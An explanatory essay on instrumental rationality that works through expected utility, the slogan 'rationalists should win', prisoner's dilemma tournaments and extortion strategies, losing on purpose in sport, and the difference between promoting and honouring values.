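# Instrumental rationality: winning, achieving goals and acting on one's values

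## What instrumental rationality is and two ways to read success

Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's ends, given what one believes. A student who wants a degree and sits down to study is instrumentally rational, and so is a burglar who wants jewels and brings the right tools. Philosophers treat it as part of practical rationality, which concerns action and intention, and some think practical rationality consists of nothing else. Decision theorists and economists have formalized it mathematically. Its counterpart, epistemic rationality, is forming accurate beliefs.

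An instrumentally rational agent's success is popularly called "winning". The word can mean beating somebody or hitting a set target, but it can also mean acting well by everything one cares about. These two kinds of success can call for different actions. A chess player who easily beats a weaker opponent has won the game, but whether she has done well by her own standards depends on what she wanted from the afternoon, and she may have wanted several things.

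### Ends, means and values

An end, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about or do. Many ends matter only because they lead to something else, as money does for most people. A final end is one the agent wants for its own sake. The standard philosophical definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), is that a person displays instrumental rationality insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends".

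In everyday speech, "means" are tools or resources. Philosophers usually apply the word to the actions that use them, and they allow an action to help achieve an end in several ways. It can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or be part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. It can also meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or prevent an obstacle, as a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. A means needs only some chance of helping.

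In the sonata case, the action and its result are hardly separate. The word "end" can refer to an action, such as lighting the room, or to a state of affairs, such as the room being lit. The difference often doesn't matter, but sometimes it determines whether a person has succeeded. Suppose a woman's end is that her brother learns the truth about a family quarrel. She achieves it no matter who tells him. But if her end is to tell him the truth herself, she can't achieve it once a neighbour has told him.

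An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the phrase "given what one believes". A woman wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. Philosophers disagree about whether she has any reason to mix that drink, given what is actually in the bottle. But her intention fits her end and her beliefs, so on a definition based on beliefs her choice is instrumentally rational, even though her belief about the bottle is false.

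A value is something an agent cares about on reflection, and it may be vaguer and broader than any goal she sets to serve it. A man who values his health might set a goal of running ten kilometres by June, and he could reach it but wreck his knees in the process. Unlike the run, health is also not something he can complete. Much of the disagreement about success starts from this difference between values and goals.

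### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists start from preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer one option to another is roughly to take it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. A utility is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome, with larger numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. Newcomers often take the word to mean money or pleasure, but the ranking can rest on any consideration, including ethical ones. The same entry describes the idea that utility must exclude ethics as a common misconception and traces it to the selfish preferences common in economic models.

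When outcomes are uncertain, it matters how much better one is than another, and a ranking alone doesn't show this. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure it. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are the same whichever zero and unit are used.

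The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + …

Each S is a way the world might turn out to be, p(S) is the probability the agent gives it, and O is the outcome of action A if the world is that way. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of an agent choosing between spending a year on a boat in the Caribbean and staying at home. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. A year aboard is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. The expected value of choosing the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the agent should sail.

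The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the view that rational agents maximise expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". Most of its rivals were prompted by infinite values, goods that can't easily be compared, vague probabilities or aversion to risk. As Thoma points out, the theory places no requirement on the content of anyone's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. David Hume's older view that reason serves the passions is similar in this respect. This feature bears on success, and the theory's defenders mostly regard it as a strength, but anyone who thinks that some ends are irrational in themselves will find the theory incomplete at best.

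The theory does require outcomes to be described fully. Thoma takes a test for this from the decision theorist James Joyce. A description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Thoma's own table fails this test. "Life on a boat, no storm damage" leaves out whether the sailor has enough money for the year, which she would care about.

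### "Rationalists should win"

The use of "winning" for success in this sense owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who founded the web forum LessWrong. His January 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, now collected on the site Read the Sequences, discusses a puzzle in which people who follow the reasoning most decision theorists endorse predictably leave with less money. Yudkowsky responded that "Rational agents should WIN". He argued that people should drop a way of reasoning if it reliably leaves them worse off than the alternative, however respectable it looks.

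He anticipated that readers might take winning to mean selfishness or short-term thinking. The same essay rejects that reading and says that an agent who cares about other people should go and "win their happiness". But readers could overlook this disclaimer among the surrounding material, which included quotations from the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi about cutting the enemy and an instruction to pay attention to the money. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality is systematized winning* later described the principle as doing what works, "whatever the method, whatever the means". In context, that phrase is about giving up bad habits of thought, but on its own it could seem to approve of using any means to get what one wants.

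In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using the phrase because it seemed to convey something other than what he meant. He was bothered by a magical reading of it, in which anyone who adopted the name "rationalist" would get everything they wanted without effort. He had meant that people who lose repeatedly should suspect their reasoning, rather than excuse their losses by saying they reasoned properly. He tried "systematized winning" as a substitute, which emphasizes methods that do well over many cases rather than any single victory.

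Some of his readers objected instead to the word "winning" itself. One wrote that it calls to mind the man who climbs the corporate ladder by dishonesty and betrayal, or the debater who humiliates every opponent until nobody wants to talk to him. The same reader added that it often means success as other people define it, which may not be what one wants. Another found that two of the dictionary's three senses involved a contest against somebody. Defenders replied that internet slang had long used "win" for any project that does its job, and that a definition that makes a win-win outcome a contradiction is a poor one.

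Yudkowsky's considered definition of instrumental rationality, in Read the Sequences' *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, is "systematically achieving your values". This need not be selfish, because "your values" covers anything you care about, including other people. Winning need not come at anyone's expense, and a life can be about collaboration or self-sacrifice. When people disagree over the word "rational", he recommends using a more exact word. For example, a person near a child on the railway tracks might say that running away is the "self-benefiting" thing to do, but still hope that they would try to drag the child clear.

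This makes Yudkowsky's meaning clear, but his critics had a point about his choice of word. In December 2023 he wrote that he would have used more technical language if he had thought harder about how phrases lose their context on the internet. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later essay from the same community, credits the slogan with correcting "straw vulcans", people so attached to rituals of logic that they don't notice when the rituals get in the way of their real goals. It also calls "rationality is winning" a bit of a trap. Plenty of people win by copying their neighbours and working hard, which may involve little skill in reasoning.

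Jesse Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, went further in *Winning isn't enough* (2024). They argue that "winning" gives very little guidance however it is defined. Either it allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions to count as rational, or it sets an objective that, without further assumptions, is unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants. The worried readers had noticed the second danger, which arises because people focus on a score they can read instead of values they can't.

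### The narrow reading and the broad reading

Success can be read narrowly, as beating others or hitting one explicit target, or broadly, as acting well in light of everything the agent values, including other people if the agent cares about them.

A thoroughly selfish agent can succeed on the broad reading by looking after only itself, so the reading is not a moral theory. It differs from the narrow reading by taking into account more of what the agent cares about. The two coincide for a competitor who cares about nothing except the title.

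The main advantage of the narrow reading is that one can check it. One LessWrong contributor rejected Yudkowsky's wording because "values" was too vague, whereas anyone can tell whether they have achieved a goal. The same writer also recommended choosing a single prime goal, fixing it permanently and altering one's values to suit it. This is consistent, but it shows where the preference for checkable targets can lead. The writer advised choosing the prime goal by asking which value one would keep if one could keep only one. It is hard to see why a value with the authority to determine the goal should lose that authority once the goal is chosen.

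The broad reading has two versions. The outcome version treats values only as results to bring about, while the conduct version also treats them as standards for how one acts. If someone values honesty only as a result, she wants fewer people deceived and will tell one lie when it reliably prevents two. If honesty is also a standard for her own conduct, she has a reason not to tell that lie, even though refusing means more lies are told overall. Yudkowsky's wording leans towards the outcome version. He describes instrumental rationality as steering reality, and as the art of choosing actions that "lead to outcomes ranked higher in your preferences".

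Decision theorists can fit much of the conduct version into the same framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains that the character of an act can be treated as a property of all its possible outcomes, so "I lied" is part of the description of every outcome the lie might have. The agent can give their own lies a different weight from other people's. Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit in because nearly every act carries some small chance of breaking one.

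### A game of chess

Ana is playing chess with an old friend, who is tired. She can rush the friend by moving fast and pressing for quick replies, or she can play normally. If she rushes, her chance of winning is 0.8 and the chance that they have a good evening is 0.5. If she plays normally, those chances are 0.5 and 0.95.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and nothing else is worth anything. Then the expected utility of each option equals its chance of winning, so Ana should rush. Now suppose a good evening is worth 4 more points, whether she wins or loses.

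| | Only the win counts | A good evening adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rush the friend | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Play normally | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3 |

Ana should play normally, and by a wide margin.

The lottery method gives the 4 a meaning that Ana could check against her own preferences. On this scale a good evening with a lost game is worth 4, a good evening with a win is worth 5, and a bad evening with a loss is worth 0. So Ana would be indifferent between a certain good evening with a loss and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a good evening with a win and a 0.2 chance of a bad evening with a loss. The result doesn't depend on her valuing the evening this highly. The two options tie when a good evening is worth two thirds of a point, so anyone who values it at least as much as the win, which is worth 1 point, should play normally.

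Joyce's rule about describing outcomes also applies to Ana. If she would rather win and have a good evening than win and have a bad one, then "Ana wins" doesn't fully describe any outcome. On Joyce's account, as Thoma reports it, an agent may rationally simplify a problem to the extent that she is justified in believing the full problem would have the same solution. Ana's simplified problem has the opposite solution. If she cares about the evening, counting only the win is a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without appealing to kindness.

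Both columns leave out the conduct version. Ana might think it shabby to rush a tired friend, even if the friend takes it well and the evening isn't spoiled. She could subtract a penalty from every outcome of rushing. Even if she gave the evening no weight, a penalty of more than 0.3 points would make her play normally. Or she might think she shouldn't trade shabby behavior for a better chance of checkmate at all, in which case any finite penalty would misdescribe her view.

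In each of these calculations, Ana used the same formula. She multiplied each utility by its probability, added the results and chose the option with the larger total. The calculations differed in what earned points, which she had to specify herself. A player who cares only about winning and a player who cares about the evening can both maximise expected utility correctly, so we cannot use the formula to decide which reading of success is right.

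## Choosing between beating others and getting what one values

Ana's chess game could have only one winner. In many other dealings, both sides can do well or both can do badly. Two flatmates can keep their kitchen clean or let it get filthy, and two countries can disarm or pay for ever larger armies. Here an agent who tries to do better than the other side may act differently from one who tries to do well. Game theorists have studied this difference mostly through one small game.

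### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. These are the payoffs researchers use most often:

| | Your points | Other player's points | Your lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only you defect | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Only the other player defects | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A player's absolute payoff is the number of points she collects. Her relative payoff, or lead, is her points minus the other player's. A player who cares only about her lead has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since both players score the same either way, even though mutual cooperation earns her three times as many points.

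If the players meet only once, both aims favour defecting. A defector gets 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against another defector, and in each case she also does better relative to the other player. But two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Panchekha, in *Rational Rationality*, takes this as a reason to reject the slogan "rationality is winning" for games with several players, because winning them often depends on other people acting as one would like. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a disposition to cooperate can benefit a player even in a single meeting, but most game theorists accept that a player who wants points should defect.

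When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can beat an opponent but score fewer points than by cooperating. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Over 100 rounds, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 99. The defector wins the match, but with only about a third of the 300 points that two tit-for-tat players would each get by cooperating throughout and drawing.

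No opponent can beat tit for tat by more than 5 points. A player who defects alone gains 5 points on the other, and a round in which both do the same thing leaves the gap unchanged, so the final gap is 5 times the difference in their numbers of defections. Tit for tat answers each defection in the next round, which it can't do after the last round, so its opponent finishes either level or 5 points ahead, however long the match. Someone who knew when the match would end could cooperate 99 times, defect once at the end and win by 302 to 297. A player who wanted only the lead would have no reason to prefer this to defecting in every round and winning by 104 to 99.

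A player who gives up points to stay ahead of her opponent isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may value being ahead for its own sake. If the payoffs are utilities, they already include everything the players care about, so her payoff table should have different numbers. She is making a mistake if she wants points and pursues the lead because she thinks it is the same thing.

Beating others and getting what one values are sometimes the same aim. In a strictly zero-sum contest, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a player's lead is always twice her own payoff, and raising one raises the other. Chess is like this if the players care only about the result. The aims can also coincide when a large enough prize goes to whoever finishes ahead. Ana's evening was different because she and her friend could both enjoy it.

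### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly. He received 14 and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Under the rules, the entrants' goal was to maximise their total points.

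Tit for tat was the simplest program submitted, and it came first with an average of 504 points a match. The runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the full table of scores to count the matches each program had won. Tit for tat had won none, as it must, given the arithmetic above, and so came last by that measure. The program with the most wins, 12, beat nearly every opponent but finished near the bottom on points (eleventh according to the paper's text, twelfth according to its printed scores).

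Programs that won matches didn't always score poorly. The runner-up won 11 of its matches, and across all 15 programs the correlation between wins and points was close to zero. The correlation was clearly negative (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, where random noise sometimes changed a player's move. Rapoport and colleagues read the descriptions of Axelrod's entries and concluded that most of the entrants, though told to maximise points, had built programs to win individual encounters. It seems that many of these specialists slipped from trying to score points to trying to beat their opponents.

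Axelrod shared the results and held a second tournament, with 63 programs and match lengths unknown to the players in advance. Tit for tat won again. He credited its success partly to its being "nice" (never defecting first) and partly to its retaliating, forgiving and being easy to understand. He also advised players not to be envious, meaning they shouldn't try to get more than the other player.

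Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, so its original win was likely but not certain. A more elaborate relative of it, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. The researchers also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat.

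The result also depended on the tournament's design. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to work out who would have won if it had been played in two stages, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit for tat won only 11% of the time, while the original runner-up won 30%. The researchers complained that Axelrod never said what he meant by playing "effectively", which could be getting the most points for oneself, getting the most for both players, or finishing furthest ahead. They pointed out that nobody ranks football teams by the total goals they score in a season, so Axelrod needed to justify ranking strategies by total points.

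This is a fair criticism of tit for tat's reputation as the best way to play. It weakens Axelrod's advice about envy less, because the eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. Even an entrant who cared only about finishing first would have done badly by trying to outscore each opponent, because each opponent was only a small part of the field the entrant had to beat.

### Extortion

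Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a family of strategies, which they called extortionate, that can force an unfair share out of this game even against an opponent who plays sensibly. For thirty years it had been natural to assume that no strategy could do this. An extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the previous round. By choosing the four probabilities correctly, she can guarantee that her surplus, meaning her average points above the 1 point for mutual defection, is a fixed multiple of her opponent's.

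Here is their example for a multiple of three:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change | Her surplus minus 3 × the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "change" column is her chance of cooperating next minus what she has just done, counting 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. Each number in it is 1/26 of the number to its right. Over a long match the changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling for ever. The last column must therefore average zero too, which means her surplus is three times the other player's. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so he can't change the ratio by playing differently. Press and Dyson proved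 the result with determinants, which is why researchers call the wider family "zero-determinant strategies". *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) is the source of the simpler proof used here.

The opponent can still decide how large both surpluses are. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. The extortioner gets more than that and also finishes ahead, so extortion seems to satisfy both aims.

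An extortioner does well only if the opponent gives in. When two extortioners meet, each holds the other to a fraction of their own surplus. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they get 1 point each. Press and Dyson also noted that an opponent who realises what is going on, and thinks the extortioner might relent, faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an unfair split and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. If the extortioner has fixed her strategy and won't reconsider it, refusing achieves nothing.

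The result caused some excitement, and within months the mathematician Mike Shulman, who admired the paper, complained that it was being hyped and misinterpreted (Shulman 2012, in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*).

Hilbe and colleagues simulated extortioners in a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well. Extortion helped to break up populations of constant defectors, which allowed cooperation to develop, but it didn't last, because successful extortioners become common and then mostly meet each other. With the payoffs used in the simulations, extortioners persisted only in populations of about ten or fewer. In such a small group, a player's partner is a large share of the competition, so lowering the partner's payoff helps almost as much as raising one's own. Extortion can also last when the players come from two separate populations, such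 as a host species and the microbes living inside it. The population that adapts more slowly can end up extorting the other, and in one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus.

The largest tournaments show how much winning matches can differ from scoring well. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which 204 strategies played one another, and a strategy won a match if it outscored its opponent.

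| Strategy | Matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortioner (multiple of two) | 85% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Constant defector | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

The top scorer did win some matches. Its designers had used an automated search for the play that earned the most points, which produced a strategy that cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, saw a similar pattern in about 45,600 tournaments with entrants drawn at random from a pool of 195. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and pure extortioners generally did poorly. But the winning strategies were often somewhat extortionate, and the researchers replace Axelrod's warning against envy with the advice to "be a little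 bit envious".

The study ranked strategies by their average score, and many of the best had been trained only to maximise it. They exploited weak opponents to gain points and stopped when doing so didn't raise their score. A player who valued being ahead for its own sake would have kept going, as the extortioners did. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found a similar result in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*. In simulated populations of 164 strategies, the ones that spread best had been trained to maximise their own total payoff.

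Some strategies score well without letting an opponent get ahead. *Five rules for friendly rivalry* (2020) shows that a tiny fraction of strategies with a three-round memory cooperate fully with their own kind and never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) describes a strategy with a two-round memory, found by machine learning, that beats a wide range of opponents one-on-one and still earns high payoffs. So an agent doesn't always have to choose between beating others and scoring well, but these strategies are rare or hard to find, and a player who only tries to get ahead is unlikely to find one.

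The most recent population study is the most favourable to cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated players who copied better-scoring neighbours and occasionally switched to a random strategy. In groups of 100 with few random switches, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In groups of 1,000 with a switching rate of 1%, payoffs reached the maximum in every version. Cooperation usually collapses when cooperators become too lenient and defectors spread, but cooperators become lenient more slowly in a large and varied population. The finding is about which behaviour spreads by copying, and an individual who meets a constant defector would still be wise to defect.

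### Do people want to be ahead?

Programs do what their designers tell them. Psychologists have tested what people want by asking them to divide points between themselves and a stranger. A standard set of options looks like this:

| | For you | For the other person | Your lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| Most for yourself | 540 | 280 | 260 |
| Biggest lead | 480 | 80 | 400 |

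Somebody who takes the third option gives up 60 points to make a stranger lose 200. Psychologists call people who consistently choose this way competitive. They are usually the smallest of the three groups, often around one person in ten, while most of the others choose the equal split or the most for themselves. Anonymous choices over points are weak evidence about how somebody treats colleagues or siblings, but they do suggest that a few people will accept less for themselves to be ahead of others.

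Other experiments pit people against an extortioner. In the first, by Christian Hilbe's group, players cooperated only half as often with extortionate opponents as with generous ones. The extortioners beat the people they played, but the generous strategies made more profit. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the earlier players may have had too little chance to learn. If so, people give in once they learn that resisting is useless. Whether extortion earns more than generosity against people would then depend on how long they resist, which the two experiments don't settle.

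Incentives can also lead people to try to beat others. Knight and colleagues mention an experiment in which the more competitive player received an extra gain. Its results suggest that higher rewards promote extortion. When being ahead earns money, a player can try to get ahead without being envious.

### When it makes sense to try to win

Millions of people try to win at tennis or Scrabble with nothing at stake, and it would be odd to call them all irrational. Yet so far, trying to beat the other player has looked like a mistake unless the situation rewards it or one enjoys being ahead.

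The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an influential account of what people do when they play games. Every game has what he called a prelusory goal, which can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she must hit it with a club from a long way off. Winning is the lusory goal, which means reaching the prelusory goal by the permitted means. Golfers can be instrumentally rational in rejecting the most efficient means, because they want to play golf and not only to get the ball into the hole. According to Suits, they accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

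C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher who writes about games, built on this by separating two reasons for trying to win. In achievement play, a person tries to win because she values winning. In striving play, she takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen thinks party games such as Twister show that striving play exists, because falling over is the fun part, but only if everyone is really trying to stay up.

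A player who values winning and one who values the struggle may be indistinguishable during a game, because both try as hard as they can to win. They differ in what they should do before and after it. Suppose two friends are evenly matched at a board game and one of them finds a book of expert strategy. If she values winning, she should read it. If she values the struggle, she may have good reason not to, since she would soon win every game and both of them would be bored. She also needs to be able to drop the goal of winning when the game ends. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a person keeps making decisions according to a simplified measure that came from outside.

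In *Playing to win in order to lose*, Pruss (2024) gives an example in which he wants to cheer up a friend who is better than he is at badminton. He proposes a match, hoping that she will win. She'll enjoy winning more if he plays well, and she might notice if he didn't try. So he tries to win, even though his own victory wouldn't serve his purpose, in order to give her the chance to win a close game.

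Pruss wonders whether he would really be trying to win in this case or only acting as if he were. The doubt is reasonable, but I suspect most parents who have raced a fast teenager know the experience he describes. His example also helps with Ana's case, because she can decide to play for the sake of a good evening with her friend and then try hard for checkmate, without making checkmate the point of the evening.

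Other philosophers think this undersells victory. In *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, Morgan (2026) argues against the view that sports fans only make believe that winning matters. One of his opponents describes basketball as getting an orange sphere through a hoop, which makes it sound pointless. Morgan replies that this describes the prelusory goal. Anyone with a ladder can get a ball through a hoop. To win a basketball game, a team has to do it within the rules against people trying to stop them, which takes great skill and intense effort and has a low chance of success. He takes these to be the marks of a real achievement. He thinks its value comes from the excellent exercise of capacities central to being human.

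In an earlier post, Pruss invented a game in which he guesses a number and wins unless it is the exact number of particles in the universe. He could win with every breath. If winning were always good for the winner, he ought to play all day, which he thinks is silly. Morgan can agree, because he restricts his claim to complex games that demand real skill, and this game is easy.

If difficulty makes a victory valuable, a narrow defeat by a strong opponent should have much of the same value. Morgan accepts that playing well and losing is an achievement, but he ranks it below winning because winning is the point of the contest. He adds that a team that never wins has achieved much less. That seems right for professional sport, but less obviously right for a club player who plays the best match of her life and loses on the last point.

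His argument also gives little support to wanting only to finish ahead. A player can increase her lead by choosing weak opponents or by catching a good one on a bad day, but an easier victory is worth less as an achievement. If Ana valued winning in Morgan's way, she would want her friend to be well rested.

### Losing a match to win a tournament

At the 2012 London Olympics, the Badminton World Federation disqualified four women's doubles pairs for losing matches on purpose to get weaker opponents in the next round. The federation's code of conduct forbids "not using one's best efforts to win a match".

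The game scholar Jesper Juul pointed out that the players were doing their best to win the tournament, rather than each match (Juul (2012), in *Losing a Match to Win the Tournament*). He distinguished four things a rule about effort could demand. The strictest rule would require players to try their hardest at every moment, and the most lenient would let them do whatever the rules of play allow. The two in between would require them to try to win each match, as the federation's rule does, or to try to win the tournament. Juul leaned towards the tournament version but wasn't sure of it, since losing on purpose seemed worse to him in football than in badminton. He was sure that the organisers were to blame, because they had designed a competition in which losing could be the best move and then punished the players for losing on purpose.

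The case is awkward for the narrow reading of success, which was attractive largely because anyone can check whether an agent has hit her target. Here there were two checkable targets that required opposite actions. Someone has to decide which one matters, and the score doesn't settle that. Tit for tat was in a somewhat similar position, since it came first in Axelrod's tournaments without winning a match. But it broke no rule and sacrificed nothing that its opponents or the organisers had a right to expect.

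Juul is right that the design was bad, but this doesn't fully excuse the players. Even if they only wanted a medal, their plan ignored the chance of disqualification, and they were disqualified. Most of them presumably cared about other things too, such as their own reputations and the spectators who had paid to watch. By entering, they had also accepted a rule requiring them to try to win every match. A player who valued keeping her word would have had a reason to play properly, even if winning meant facing the best pair in the world in the next round.

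## Deciding whether the way of acting is part of the goal

A badminton player who values keeping her word seldom has to choose between the outcome and conduct versions of the broad reading, because keeping her promise normally increases the number of promises kept. She does have to choose if breaking her promise would reliably stop two team-mates from breaking theirs. The outcome version then favours breaking it, while the conduct version gives her a reason to keep it.

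### Making things and acting well

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated making from acting. A builder works to produce a house, but someone who acts well has no separate product to aim at, because "good action itself is its end". He also held that a deliberate mistake is better than an accidental one in a craft, but worse in matters of justice. A potter who makes a lopsided bowl on purpose is a better potter than one who can't make a straight one, whereas someone who cheats a neighbour on purpose is worse than someone who miscounts the change.

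One difficulty is that good actions usually aim at results, and nobody would go into battle just to be brave if the city's safety didn't depend on it. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, answers this by distinguishing a virtuous action from acting virtuously. An action is just mainly because of the result it aims at, such as each person getting what they are owed. An unjust official could perform the same action to win favour with powerful people, but he wouldn't be acting justly. For that, Aristotle also requires that the agent know what she is doing, choose the action for its own sake and act from a settled character. Grammar is similar up to a point, since a person who knows no grammar can produce a correct sentence by luck or by following someone's instructions.

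On Hirji's reading, the just action serves an end beyond itself, and acting justly is an end. Other scholars think an action counts as fully virtuous only when a virtuous person performs it, but Hirji's reading helps explain why the conduct version isn't indifferent to results, as people sometimes picture it. Nobody can act justly without doing something just, and somebody who hands out money with a noble attitude but no interest in who receives it isn't doing something just.

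The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar distinction in the early twentieth century. He called two of his four types of social action rational. In instrumentally rational action, the agent uses her expectations of things and people as means to ends she has calculated. In value-rational action, she believes in a way of behaving for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. His examples included people who act from duty, honour or a religious calling. *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* (Weintraub and Soares, 2005), a university handout, explains that means and ends are sharply separate in instrumentally rational action but can merge in value-rational action, because behaving correctly is the end.

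Weber's labels are a little confusing, because many philosophers would call both types instrumentally rational. If a woman's end is to deal honestly with her customers, telling them the truth is a means to that end, just as playing a measure is a means to playing a sonata.

A more serious problem, which Weintraub and Soares point out, is that Weber ran two distinctions together. One is between caring about results and caring about conduct. The other is between serving a single absolute end and weighing several ends against each other. Weber tended to treat conduct as absolute and results as things to weigh, but all four combinations are possible:

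| | One end overrides everything | The agent weighs several ends |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A revolutionary who will do anything for the revolution | A planner who compares the costs and benefits of a new road |
| Conduct | A person who won't lie, whatever happens | A person who lies only when a great deal is at stake |

The handout's example of someone who treats a result as absolute is the Leninist revolutionary, whose ethic, according to the handout, Weber confused with an ethic of conviction. The table also helps assess the common complaint that the conduct version is too rigid. That complaint applies to someone who won't lie whatever happens, but not to someone who treats her own lie as a serious drawback and weighs it against others.

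### Promoting a value or honouring it

The usual terms for this choice come from a 1991 essay by the philosopher Philip Pettit. Promoting a value means bringing about more of it, while honouring it means acting in accordance with it oneself. Pettit imagined deciding that what matters most in life is for people to understand the history of their species and their universe. He could honour this value by devoting himself to study, or promote it by campaigning for better education, which might leave him almost no time to study.

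Pettit thought that agents should promote whatever they value, a view philosophers call consequentialism. One of his arguments was that this view is simpler. Nearly everyone agrees that some values should be promoted. If a man values his health, it would be strange for him to honour it in a way that made him ill. Pettit therefore needs only one kind of response to values, while people who think that other values should be honoured need two and must explain which values get which response.

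This is appealing because, as Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) observe in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, there seems to be an "inexorable connection" between a state of affairs being good and our having reason to bring it about. No such connection seems to explain why anyone should refuse to tell a lie that would prevent two other lies. Nye, Plunkett and Ku argue that we can explain the refusal once we ask why good states give us reasons. On their account, a good state is one that it is fitting to want, and a fitting desire gives us reason to act on it. Respect for another person can also be fitting, and it can give us a reason not to deceive him that doesn't depend on a desire for any state of the world. If this is right, Pettit's theory is simpler because it recognises only one of the motives that can support an action, and its simplicity counts for little unless the other motives turn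 out to be mistakes.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered a way to count conduct as part of an outcome. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is how things end up, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how they got there and who chose what. Suppose a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush over and take it herself. If we look only at who ends up sitting where, her behaviour seems inconsistent, since she wants the chair and avoids it. If we include who did the choosing, she is maximising, because she ranks "the host gave me the good chair" above "I took a worse chair", and both above "I grabbed the good chair".

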